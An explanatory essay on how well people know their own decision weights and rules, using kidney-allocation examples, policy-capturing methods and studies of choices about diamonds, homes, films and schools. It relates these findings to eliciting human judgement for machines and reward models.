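# How well people know their own decision rules, and what that means for specifying human judgement for machines

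## Decision rules, weights and what it would be to know them

When people choose, they follow some procedure, and afterwards they can usually say something about it, such as which facts counted, which counted most, and how they decided. Since the 1970s, psychologists have disputed how much of these accounts is true.

The question now also matters to engineers who build machines to make, or help with, decisions that people used to make by judgement, such as which patient to treat first. These engineers want the machine to judge as people would. They can take the human standard from what people say about their judgements, from the judgements themselves, or from principles that people write down. These sources depend on self-knowledge to different degrees.

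### One kidney and two patients

One kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has waited 2 years. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited 7.

Real kidney allocation depends on facts like these. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which maintains the American registry for kidney matching and designs the allocation policy, has been working on a single score for ranking patients. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists the ten facts that would go into the score, including time waited and expected survival after the transplant. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about similar cases, in which pairs of patients differed in up to six respects, including years of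 life gained and years on the waiting list.

An attribute is a feature of an option that may bear on the choice. The example has two, years of life gained and years waited. A decision rule is the procedure that turns the facts of a case into a choice, whether or not the person who follows it can state it. One familiar rule is a weighted sum:

score = *g* × (years of life gained) + *w* × (years waited)

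The kidney goes to the patient with the higher score. The numbers *g* and *w* are weights, and a weight is how much a given change in one attribute moves the choice. With both weights at 1, patient A scores 22 and patient B scores 17, so A gets the kidney. If *w* rises to 3, the scores become 26 and 31, so B gets it.

Doubling both weights would change nothing, because only their ratio affects the outcome. That ratio is the trade-off rate, or how much of one attribute makes up for one unit of another. A leads by 10 years of life and B by 5 years of waiting, so the two are level when a year of waiting makes up for 2 years of life. Anyone with a lower rate gives the kidney to A, and anyone with a higher rate to B.

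Statements about weights are easy to misread when the scale isn't specified. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between homes and between films, and rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1 before comparing weights. If years of life gained run from 0 to 20 and years waited from 0 to 10, a person whose trade-off rate is 2 gives a year of waiting twice the weight of a year of life, but gives the full range of each attribute the same weight. It is therefore correct to say that waiting counts double when comparing single years, and that the two attributes count the same when comparing full ranges.

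A heuristic is a simplified decision rule that ignores some of the information. The simplest is to choose on a single attribute, such as giving the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life. Under that rule A wins, and would still win if B had waited 20 years, because the rule ignores waiting time. Morris and colleagues describe two other shortcuts. A person may give the same weight to every attribute they consider, or may note only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Such shortcuts are common; in the team's studies, the full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants.

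The kidney interviews show the same variety. In one pair, the first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the second had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant, who found the case very difficult, decided by years of life and chose the second patient. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out, so chose the first patient, who had waited longer. On a different pair, a third participant gave one patient three points and the other two, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more. Keswani and colleagues also found people who mixed the methods, including one who put years of life first and considered dependents only if the two patients were close.

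A weighted sum and a single-attribute rule often pick the same patient, so distinguishing them requires cases where they pick different ones. In each pair below, patient A would gain more years of life and patient B has waited longer.

| Decision rule | A gains 10 more years; B has waited 5 years longer | A gains 1 more year; B has waited 8 years longer | A gains 5 more years; B has waited 7 years longer |
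|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum; a year of waiting makes up for 1 year of life | A | B | B |
| Weighted sum; a year of waiting makes up for 3 years of life | B | B | B |
| Years of life only | A | A | A |
| Waiting only | B | B | B |
| Years of life, or waiting if the gap in life is 2 years or less | A | B | A |

The second and fourth rules give the same answer on all three pairs, although one of them does not use years of life. They would give different answers on a pair in which A would gain 12 more years of life than B and B had waited 1 year longer than A.

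Many rules also reshape an attribute before they use it. Some interviewees counted dependents as none or any, so that a second child added nothing. Others had heard from the interviewers that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and treated waiting time as important only once it reached that range. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, therefore split a decision rule into two steps: the person first processes each attribute, then combines the results. For the two patients, one version of their model is

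probability of choosing A = σ( [*h*₁(A) + *h*₂(A)] − [*h*₁(B) + *h*₂(B)] )

Here *h*₁ turns years of life gained into points, and *h*₂ does the same for years waited. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns A's lead in points into the probability of choosing A, which is one half when the two patients tie. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ each multiply their input by a constant weight, the result is a weighted sum with some randomness in the choice. If *h*₂ is zero everywhere, the person chooses on years of life alone. If *h*₂ is flat except for a jump at 5 years, the person uses a threshold, and the weight of "one more year of waiting" is large at that point and zero everywhere else.

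Official rules have the same two parts. Healio's conference report *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021) describes a score that is the sum of ten terms, each a weight multiplied by a characteristic such as waiting time. But the committee also needs a scale that converts each characteristic into points. For distance from the donor hospital, Temple describes a draft scale on which a patient keeps full points out to 50 nautical miles, 85% of them at 250 miles and 25% at 500. The patient loses points about three times as fast per mile between 250 and 500 miles as between 50 and 250, which nobody could work out from the weight on distance alone.

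### Four things to know about a choice

Someone who has just given the kidney to patient A might know any of four separate things: what they chose, which attributes mattered, how much each mattered, and how they combined the attributes.

A person can be clear about a choice without knowing which attributes produced it. In one interview pair, patient A was ahead on dependents, years of life and body weight, while B was ahead on hours of work and time waited. One participant quickly picked A because every attribute they considered relevant favoured that patient. Keswani and colleagues note that easy cases like this do not reveal the attributes' order of importance, and that the order was clearer when the attributes conflicted.

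People can know which attributes mattered to their decisions without knowing how much each one mattered. The interviewers offered five descriptions of how a person might decide, and many participants said the closest to their own method was to give each attribute a weight and add up the results. When the interviewers asked for the weights, the participants could rank the attributes but could not put figures on them. Two people with the same ranking can still make different decisions. Both might correctly say that they count a year of life for more than a year of waiting, but for the first a year of waiting might make up for 0.9 years of life, and for the second only 0.1. In the table's middle pair, where A would gain 1 more year of life and B has waited 8 years longer, the first person gives the kidney to B and the second gives it to A.

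People can know their weights well without knowing how they combine them. A person may correctly say that years of life come first and waiting second, but not know whether they add the two together or consider waiting only when the years of life are close. The first and last rules in the table differ in this way, and they lead to different choices on the third pair. Some people have no single weight for an attribute, because the weight depends on the value of another attribute. Two interviewees, for example, counted a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young.

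Conversely, a person may know the method without knowing the weights. The interviewees who favoured adding up weights described themselves this way, but their word is the only evidence for it. The interviewers did not fit a rule to anyone's choices, and many participants confused how they made their own decisions with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Morris and colleagues were able to check what people said about themselves. They asked about weights and method in separate questions and scored the answers separately, which is the right design if people can have one kind of knowledge without the other.

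An outsider who sees only the choices faces the same gaps. Cousins and colleagues fitted a range of models separately to each of 15 people's kidney choices. On average, a weighted-sum model predicted 90% of the choices they had held back for testing, and so did their own model, which allows thresholds and attributes that depend on one another. A modeller could therefore predict most of a person's choices without knowing how the person makes them.

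### Introspective access and the lucky guess

Suppose a woman says, correctly, "I go by years of life." She could have come to believe this in any of three ways. She may have noticed herself comparing the two patients' figures and ignoring the rest. She may instead remember that in the last ten cases she always picked the patient with more life to gain, and have inferred her rule from that. Or she may believe, as many people do, that scarce organs should go where they do most good, and have assumed that she is like everyone else.

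Introspective access is first-person knowledge of a mental process that an outside observer of the same behaviour lacks. Morris and colleagues compare it to hearing a song in your head, as opposed to inferring that a song must be playing there because you have been humming it. To test for such access, they showed each observer all the choices that one other person had made, and paid the observer for accurately stating that person's weights and method. Observers can infer these from the choices and from common beliefs about how people choose. If they are as accurate as the person who made the choices, that person's report can be explained without introspection.

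If observers do worse than the person who chose, introspection becomes the more likely explanation, but not the only one. The person may remember earlier decisions that the observer never saw, or hold a private theory such as "I could never live in a small house". Morris and colleagues think these sources are unlikely to explain all of a person's advantage over observers, but they accept that their data do not rule them out.

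The source of a person's report about their own decision rule matters to someone building a machine, even though a correct guess might seem as good as real access when the machine only needs the right rule. If the person inferred the rule from their own past choices, the builder learns little from the report that they couldn't infer from the same choices, and the builder would probably calculate more accurately. If the report comes from common belief, it will be right for typical people and wrong for anyone unusual, and the builder can't tell from the report which kind of person gave it. Stated weights add most when they contain information that is in neither the record of choices nor the wider culture.

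### Three ways to put human judgement into a machine

The most direct way is to ask people for the rule and program what they say. This assumes that people know which attributes matter to them, how much each matters and how they combine them, and that they can put all of it into words or numbers. The American kidney score began partly like this. In a public exercise, people set priorities among the attributes while the committee worked on converting each attribute into points (OPTN, 2022). The committee used the answers for its first set of weights. According to Temple, it then wrote down what it wanted the policy to achieve, such as equal access for patients who are easier and harder to match, and worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find the weights that would come closest. People may find it easier to say what results they want than how much weight a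 year of waiting should get.

A second way is to collect choices and fit a rule to them. This assumes only that people know which option they would choose, and that the choice expresses a view they held before they were asked. Somebody still has to decide which attributes the cases describe. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) first asked participants to name attributes, then built cases from the top three: age, drinking habits and general health. A new group chose which of two fictional patients, who might be 30 or 70 years old, should get a single kidney. The weights came from these choices, but the attributes came from what people said, so the model could not include an attribute that people use without knowing it. Choices can also be unsteady. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants saw some pairs of kidney patients several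 times and did not always give the same answer.

The third way, which matters most for language models, is to have people write general principles or rate what the machine produces. Writing principles requires people to be able to say in general terms what guides their verdicts, including verdicts on cases they have not yet met, while rating requires only that they can recognise the better of two outputs. A hospital might write, "Prefer the patient who will benefit most, but let nobody wait unreasonably long." Most people could agree with that, but it does not decide between patient A and patient B, because it gives no rate for trading benefit against waiting time, and whoever or whatever applies it has to supply one. With ratings, a person reads two recommendations, one for each patient, and marks the better. Developers then train a reward model, which learns from many such comparisons to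 score outputs, and use its scores to train the machine. Cousins and colleagues count this among the methods that fit a rule to human choices, with the same weakness as the others. The developer picks the form of the model in advance and assumes that it can predict what people would decide, whether or not it resembles the way they decide.

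## How a stated rule is compared with the rule that fits a person's choices

To test whether people know their own decision rules, researchers compare a person's stated rule, which the person gives when asked, with the fitted rule, which researchers infer from the person's choices using a statistical model. The usual method is policy capturing, also called judgement analysis. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes the method's purpose as bringing out the consistent policy that underlies a person's inconsistent judgements.

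### Policy capturing, step by step

The researcher first writes a set of cases whose attributes vary, ideally independently of each other. The cases might be kidney patients who differ in how many years of life a transplant would add and how many years they have waited. If the patients with the most to gain had always waited longest, the researcher could not tell which factor influenced the judgements.

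The person then judges every case, either by rating each patient or by choosing between two. This method needs many cases. In the 78 papers that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled for *Determinants of linear judgment*, participants made an average of 88 judgements each. Morris and colleagues asked each person for 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed about that many to measure one individual's weights accurately.

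Next comes the fitting. For ratings, the standard model is linear:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (years of life gained) + *b*₂ × (years waited) + *e*

Regression finds the values of *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that bring the formula's predictions closest to the ratings. *b*₁ is the change in the predicted rating for each additional year of life a patient would gain, with waiting time held constant. The last term, *e*, is the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one.

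For choices between two patients, the model is logistic:

probability of choosing A = σ( *b*₁ × (A's lead in years of life) + *b*₂ × (A's lead in years waited) )

A lead is negative when B is ahead. As before, σ is the S-shaped curve σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), but *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The constant *b*₀ cancels because it is the same for both patients. The ratio of the weights still gives the trade-off rate, but their overall size now matters too, because it shows how consistently the person follows the rule. Doubling both weights makes the person more likely to choose the favoured patient.

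Finally, the researcher asks the person how much weight they give each attribute. In many studies, people answer by dividing 100 points among the attributes (Beckstead, 2007, *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*). Asking for weights takes only a few answers, whereas inferring them from judgements usually takes many more (John and Edwards, 1978, *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*).

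### A worked comparison

Suppose years of life gained range from 0 to 20 in the cases, and years waited from 0 to 10. A person makes 100 choices, and the logistic model fitted to them has coefficients of 0.15 per year of life and 0.10 per year of waiting. The person says the two attributes counted equally.

The researcher must put both rules on the same scale before comparing them. Moving across the full range adds 20 × 0.15 = 3 for years of life and 10 × 0.10 = 1 for waiting. Three quarters of the total comes from years of life, so the fitted weights are 75/25. If the person's 50/50 also refers to full ranges, the two rules differ considerably, and on some pairs they lead to different choices of patient. In the pair below, A would gain 6 more years of life than B, and B has waited 5 years longer than A.

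| Rule | A's advantage from years of life | B's advantage from waiting | Favoured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 75/25 | 6 × 0.15 = 0.90 | 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | A |
| Stated, 50/50 | 0.5 × 6/20 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 5/10 = 0.25 | B |

Under the fitted rule, A leads by 0.40, which gives a 60% chance on the logistic curve that the person picks A. The trade-off rates also differ between the rules. A year of waiting makes up for two thirds of a year of life under the fitted rule and 2 years under the stated rule.

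Most studies have more than two attributes, and many reduce the comparison to one number per person, the correlation between the stated and the fitted weights. John and Edwards show that this can be badly misleading. Weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although one person almost ignores the second attribute and the other treats the two almost equally. In the kidney example, a stated 51/49 would correlate perfectly with the fitted 75/25, while the correlation for a stated 50/50 is undefined because the stated weights do not vary. The problem shrinks as the number of attributes grows, but a high correlation still shows only that the weights rise and fall together. Morris and colleagues therefore also calculated the average gap between each stated weight and the fitted one.

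### Mismatches without poor self-knowledge

Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that both rules are reconstructions of how a person judged. The researcher recovers one from the judgements by statistics, and the person recovers the other by describing how they judged. Either reconstruction can fail, so a mismatch does not necessarily show that the person in the example overrates the part that waiting plays in their choices. A fair test needs two procedures that can each capture the original process.

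Noise is the most common problem in fitting a rule to a person's choices. People apply their rules somewhat inconsistently, so a limited number of choices gives only rough weights. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, people's judgements correlated 0.80 on average with the predictions of a linear model fitted to those judgements. A correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may come from parts of the person's rule that the model cannot represent, such as an attribute the researcher left out. A researcher can present some cases twice to estimate how much is inconsistency. In a study of university salaries that Doherty and colleagues recount, 25 of the 175 profiles were repeats.

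Noise lowers the correlation between stated and fitted weights even if the person knows their rule well. The standard attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fitted weights × reliability of stated weights)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher can estimate it for fitted weights by fitting the model separately to each half of the choices and comparing the results. If the true correlation between stated and fitted weights is 0.9, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.62, which would suggest mediocre self-knowledge. Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would show a correlation of only 0.69. The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of weights are unrelated, and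 the accuracy of any correction based on it depends on the accuracy of the reliability estimates.

Noise can also cause the fitted rule to leave out attributes that the person used. Many researchers count an attribute as used only if its coefficient is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. In an illustrative analysis by Beckstead, with 30 cases and six attributes, one attribute had a coefficient of 0.267, which was not significant. If that was its true effect, the test would miss it 58% of the time. A person who truthfully said that the attribute mattered would then seem to be mistaken.

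In a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, seven livestock experts rated breeding pigs from written descriptions and from photographs. Using the same counting rule for both, the researchers concluded that each expert used about ten of the 11 attributes when judging 128 descriptions, but only about one in 16 judgements of photographs. Beckstead recalculated how strongly each attribute was related to the judgements, and for four of the seven experts the typical relationship was stronger with the photographs. Small samples tend to inflate such figures, so this doesn't prove that the experts used as much information from photographs as from descriptions. But 16 judgements were far too few to show that they used less.

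Correlated attributes make the fitted weights less certain. If years of life and years waited correlate at 0.9 across the cases, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. The model can then predict the choices well even though the split of weight between the two attributes is almost arbitrary. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that different indices of importance often disagree when attributes are correlated, so the choice of index matters. It argues for the plain coefficient, which is the expected change in the rating per unit of the attribute. The coefficient's expected value does not depend on how the attributes are correlated in the cases.

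A stated weight may refer to single years or to full ranges. Suppose the person in the example meant that a year of waiting counts the same as a year of life. Their rule would then favour A by 6 years to 5, like the fitted rule. The right comparison for this person is with the per-year weights of 0.15 and 0.10, or 60/40, which is much closer to what they said. Someone else may mean that both facts deserve equal attention, or may be describing how a hospital ought to decide instead of how they decide themselves, a confusion common among the kidney interviewees.

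A mismatch can also come from fitting the wrong kind of rule. Suppose someone decides only by years of life, but misreads two of 40 pairs and gives the kidney to a patient who had waited far longer. When a weighted sum is fitted to these choices, the slips can be modelled partly as randomness, but they can also result in some weight on waiting. The fitted weights might be 85 for years of life and 15 for waiting, and the person's correct report of 100/0 would count as an error. If someone chose between homes using only one of the nine attributes, any of the other eight could gain weight in the same way.

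Morris and colleagues dealt with this by fitting six candidate rules to each person's choices, including some that give weight to only one attribute. Their procedure penalises flexible rules, so it selects the full weighted sum only if that rule explains the choices better by enough to justify its extra flexibility. They also asked participants to rate how much they had cared about each attribute, tick the ones they had cared about at all, and name the one they had used most, so that people with simple rules could report them. When the team tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose rules they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. But these simulated choosers followed the kinds of rule that the procedure looks for, in which a person's weights stay the same throughout and no attribute changes the weight of another.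 Further checks suggested that the participants did not depart strongly from these assumptions, though some of the kidney interviewees in the previous section described rules that would.

### When different weights give the same choices

A mismatch in weights may also make little practical difference. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example with two unrelated attributes, X and Y, measured on the same standardised scale. One rule counts Y double and the other counts X double. The rules' trade-off rates differ by a factor of four, but their scores correlate at 0.80.

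Dawes calls a linear model improper if its weights were not chosen to best fit the outcome it predicts. The weights may be equal, intuitive or random. He and his colleague Corrigan generated 10,000 models with random weights for each of several prediction problems, fixing only whether each attribute counted for or against. One problem was to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about them. The random models' predictions correlated 0.51 on average with the actual grades. The correlation was 0.50 for models fitted to the judgements of 80 other students, and 0.60 for equal weights. Dawes attributes this to what decision theorists call a flat maximum, where large changes in weights near the best ones hardly change the output.

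A rule's success at predicting a person's choices is therefore weak evidence that its weights are right. A stated or fitted rule may predict most of the choices even if its weights are quite wrong. Dawes also uses the psychologist Hoffman's term "paramorphic representation" for models of this kind, which simulate a person's judgements but do not imply that the person calculates a weighted sum.

In the kidney example, if patients are spread evenly over both ranges and the two attributes are unrelated, the 75/25 and 50/50 rules favour the same patient in about 85% of pairs. In half of all pairs, one patient is ahead on both attributes, so any positive weights favour that patient. In the other half, each patient leads on one attribute, and the two rules favour different patients about 30% of the time.

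John and Edwards think that these conflicts are the cases that matter for choice. An option that is no better than some rival on any attribute, and worse on at least one, would never be chosen under any sensible weights. Once the researcher removes such options, the attributes of the rest tend to be negatively correlated, because an option that is weaker than another on one attribute must be stronger on a different one. Dawes's result holds when attributes are unrelated or positively correlated, so it does little to justify equal weights here. According to the analyses that John and Edwards review, using equal weights in these cases can lead to a choice that is substantially worse, by the person's true weights, than the best option available.

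Dawes describes a choice in which the weights made only a small difference. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones, and the city accepted the result. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse overall than some rival, so any weights would have led to one of those eight. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight, where more stopping power meant more risk of harm.

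For anyone building a machine, it matters which way the two rules disagree as well as how often. Whenever they disagree in the kidney example, the fitted rule gives the kidney to the patient with more life to gain, and the stated rule gives it to the one who has waited longer. Across 1,000 such pairs, using the fitted rule instead of the stated one would move about 150 kidneys, all from patients who have waited longer to patients with more life to gain.

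### Recognising one's own rule, and competing with an observer

Some people may know their weights but be unable to express them as numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this in 1989. Forty accounting students evaluated 160 hypothetical job offers, each described by 19 attributes, and the researchers fitted a rule to each student's evaluations. Students who came back for a second session tried to pick out their own rule from a table of all 40. Guessing would succeed one time in 40. Doherty and colleagues compare the task to picking your own face out of a set of photographs, which is much easier than describing it in words and numbers.

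The recognition test has a weakness, because the researchers printed a zero in place of every weight that was not statistically significant, and most students said they had used the zeros to find their own row. Beckstead objects that the pattern of zeros depends partly on the significance test. With 160 cases and 19 attributes, the test could detect a weight as small as 0.008 if the model explained 90% of the variance in a student's evaluations, but only weights of at least 0.039 if it explained 50%. A stricter or looser test would have changed which weights were printed as zeros, and might have made the task harder or easier. A student could also find the right row by remembering one unusual feature of their rule, such as a job attribute that hardly anyone else cared about, without knowing the rest.

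The observer design, described in the previous section, adds a second person who answers the same questions about the participant's rule, for comparison. Morris and colleagues showed each observer the same 100 pairs of options the participant had seen. For each pair, the observer learned after seven seconds which option the participant had chosen and had to click on it, so that both performed the same sequence of actions.

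The researchers score the participant and an observer against the same fitted rule, so noise in that rule lowers both scores, and the gap between them is more informative than either score alone. It is harder to correct for fitting the wrong kind of rule. Suppose a participant gave extra weight to waiting time only when it exceeded five years, but the researchers fitted a weighted sum. An observer who assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes could match or beat the participant's score by describing a rule the participant never used.

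## How accurately people report their weights and rules

In 1971 the psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early research on stated weights and concluded that the weights people gave were usually poor. Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little access to their own mental processes, called this a fair assessment of the literature. But they also described the evidence of some match between stated and fitted weights as "impressive". John and Edwards objected in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights* (1978) that Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion was already out of date. They wrote that newer studies had not confirmed it but influential papers still cited it.

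The way researchers tested people may partly explain why their reports seemed inaccurate. Morris and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone uses a full weighted sum, mostly tested small groups of undergraduates, and attached no consequences to the choices. Someone who chose based on one attribute and said so could easily have looked mistaken.

### Weights learned from diamond prices

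John and Edwards tried to get around the problem by teaching people a rule whose weights the researchers already knew. Nine students sat at a screen that showed diamonds one at a time, each with scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat. The student guessed a price, and the computer then displayed the true one, which came from a formula:

price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + random error

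The students never saw the formula. After 100 diamonds they ranked the four attributes, then gave the least important one 10 points and scored the others in proportion. A student who had learned the formula perfectly would have given colour 10, clarity 20, cut 40 and carat 80.

The researchers priced the 100 diamonds again using each student's stated weights, and correlated the results with prices based on the true weights. The median correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.76 for equal weights and 0.86 for pricing by carat alone. But a high correlation doesn't require precise weights. If the four attributes are unrelated and equally spread, someone who knew only their order of importance, and gave them weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, would score 0.97. The students' rankings alone also did as well as their points. So the experiment is good evidence that most of them knew which attributes counted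 for more, but weak evidence that they knew how much more.

Three of the nine gave reports that did not fit their own guesses. Their guesses followed the formula well, but all three ranked cut first when carat counted for twice as much. John and Edwards suggest that the three may have been repeating a common belief about real diamonds.

In a second experiment with eight more students, some of the attributes were correlated. For four students, colour and clarity rose together, and all four reported weights that produced accurate prices. The other four saw diamonds in which better colour went with worse clarity, and better cut with fewer carats. Two of them never learned the prices properly. Of the two who did, one reported accurate weights and the other's were far off. Two people are too few to show how accurately people report their weights in such cases, where wrong weights do the most damage.

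John and Edwards took their results as strong evidence that people are aware of their own cognitive processes. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that when experts such as doctors and stockbrokers report their rules accurately, they might just be remembering formal rules from their training. That can't explain the diamond results, since nobody taught the students a rule in words. However, the students could still have been reporting what they had learned about diamond prices rather than how they had made their guesses. A better test of self-knowledge would use choices that depend on the person's own preferences, where there is no correct answer to learn.

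### Students and doctors who looked for their own rules

In the 1989 recognition test, students picked out their own job-offer rules far more often than chance would predict. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, again found recognition well above chance. If people can recognise a rule that they could not have written down, some of the poor stated weights in the older evidence reflect trouble turning knowledge into numbers.

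Even without the clue from the printed zeros, people can recognise their rule only after someone has fitted it, so recognition is more useful for checking a model of someone's judgement than for building one.

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, gave a similar task to 32 British family doctors. The doctors tried to pick out the descriptions of their own prescribing from a set that also described their colleagues'. Some descriptions were rules the researchers had fitted to the doctors' decisions, and others were rules the doctors had stated themselves. They were no better at identifying their own stated rules than their fitted ones.

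If a doctor fails to pick out their fitted rule in a recognition test, and does no better with a description they supplied themselves, the failure may have more to do with memory, or with the difficulty of telling several similar rules apart, than with not knowing how they prescribe. This result also counts against the idea that the stated rule is the doctor's real self-image and the fitted rule is foreign to them, because the stated rule should then have been easier to recognise.

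### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues studied choices that depended on people's own preferences, and fitted shortcuts as well as weighted sums to those choices. They recruited Americans online, in samples that matched the national population in age, race and gender. In their first study, 237 people chose between the same 100 pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. In the second, 251 people each saw a different set of pairs, to check whether the first results depended on the particular homes. In the third, 235 people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

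Each option appeared as a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, or a film's plot, dialogue and cinematography. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report on it.

| Measure | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
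| Average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation over each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average gap between a stated and a fitted weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

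About half of the people choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, based their choices on a single attribute. Their fitted weights were 1 or −1 for that attribute and 0 for the other eight. Most of them could say which attribute they had used, which was enough to give them a perfect correlation. The second row of the table shows that including these people raises the averages only slightly.

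The single-attribute users matter more on another measure, in which the researchers pooled everyone's weights in one regression. The standardised slope would be 1 if stated and fitted weights matched perfectly. When the researchers left out the single-attribute users, the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first study of homes, from 0.74 to 0.58 in the second, and from 0.52 to 0.43 for films. The reports of people with more complicated rules were still informative, but less precise than the headline correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 suggest.

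People can also score well by knowing which attributes they ignored. Someone who correctly gives six attributes a weight of zero can come close to a high correlation, even if they are confused about the other three. The third row of the table therefore covers only each person's three heaviest attributes. For homes, the correlations stayed high. For films, the average was 0.42, so people choosing films often had only a rough idea of how their main considerations compared.

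One possible reason for the difference is that the films were real. Films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too, and correlated attributes make fitted weights less certain. If so, some of the error in the film study comes from the fitted weights rather than the participants.

The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, even though the researchers paid only the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so an attentive stranger could work out a good deal about why someone preferred certain homes, but much less about why they preferred certain films.

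People's advantage over observers could come from introspection, or from private memories or theories about themselves. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such memories and theories and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, though they should have had more memories to draw on. Observers who resembled the person in traits such as age and gender were no more accurate than other observers, though they should have shared more of the person's assumptions. These checks make memories and theories less likely explanations, but they would not detect a theory that only one person holds.

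The researchers also described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation between stated and fitted weights. The average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The predictions were still too low when the researchers counted only people who had used several attributes, so the single-attribute users don't explain the gap between the predicted and actual correlations.

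### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much less flattering conclusion. They asked Americans to imagine choosing a high school for their children. In their main design, each person made 14 choices among three schools that differed on seven attributes, including graduation rate, average test score and other parents' ratings. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. In one of the four studies, all 202 participants were parents whose oldest child was between 14 and 19. The other three studies included both parents and people without children.

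Among the parents, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.54. It was 0.52 in the mixed group that saw the same schools, so having a teenager made no clear difference. If the parents had chosen by their stated weights instead of their fitted ones, they would have picked a different school in about 16% of cases. In the other studies, the figure was between 18% and 21%.

A perfect correlation was not possible, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. To find the ceiling, the researchers simulated people who always chose by a real participant's stated weights, then fitted weights to the simulated choices. For the parents, the ceiling was 0.77. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.54 by 0.77 gives about 0.70, a crude estimate of the correlation without measurement error. This may still be too low, because the simulated people never made slips.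 Real people do, so even someone with perfect self-knowledge would probably score below 0.77.

The correlations of 0.54 for schools and 0.80 for homes aren't comparable, so they don't show that people understand their taste in homes better than their taste in schools. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the attributes, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across people and averaged those. Suppose one parent says that graduation rate accounted for 40% of their decisions when their choices show 30%, and another says 30% when their choices show 40%. If graduation rate was the most important attribute for both, they could each get a high correlation by the first method. By the second, the correlation for graduation rate between these two parents would be negative, because the one who reported the higher weight actually gave it the lower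 weight.

The second method is harsher, but it has the advantage of giving no credit for knowing what nearly everyone cares about, such as graduation rates. It tests whether people know how they differ from others, which is the part of a stated rule that a builder cannot get from common belief. The school results show that participants had some of this knowledge, but it was limited. Cash and Oppenheimer say their participants did not know how much weight they had placed on the attributes, which seems too strong for a correlation of 0.54 when the ceiling was at most 0.77.

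In their last study, some participants saw an extra attribute, an overall grade from A+ to F that a fictional school-rating website had given each school. The researchers thought the grade might make people's own rules simpler and easier to report, but it didn't. People consistently underestimated how much they relied on the grade, putting it at 6% to 12% of the total weight when its fitted weight was 12% to 17%, depending on the version of the study.

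### Knowing how the attributes were combined

Participants' reports of how they chose were less impressive than their reports of weights. Morris and colleagues described three shortcuts in plain language: using only one attribute, weighting all attributes equally, and considering only which option is better on each attribute. They checked that participants understood each shortcut and asked how well it described what they had done. Each participant's answers together pointed to one of six methods. For between 35% and 47% of participants, this was the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

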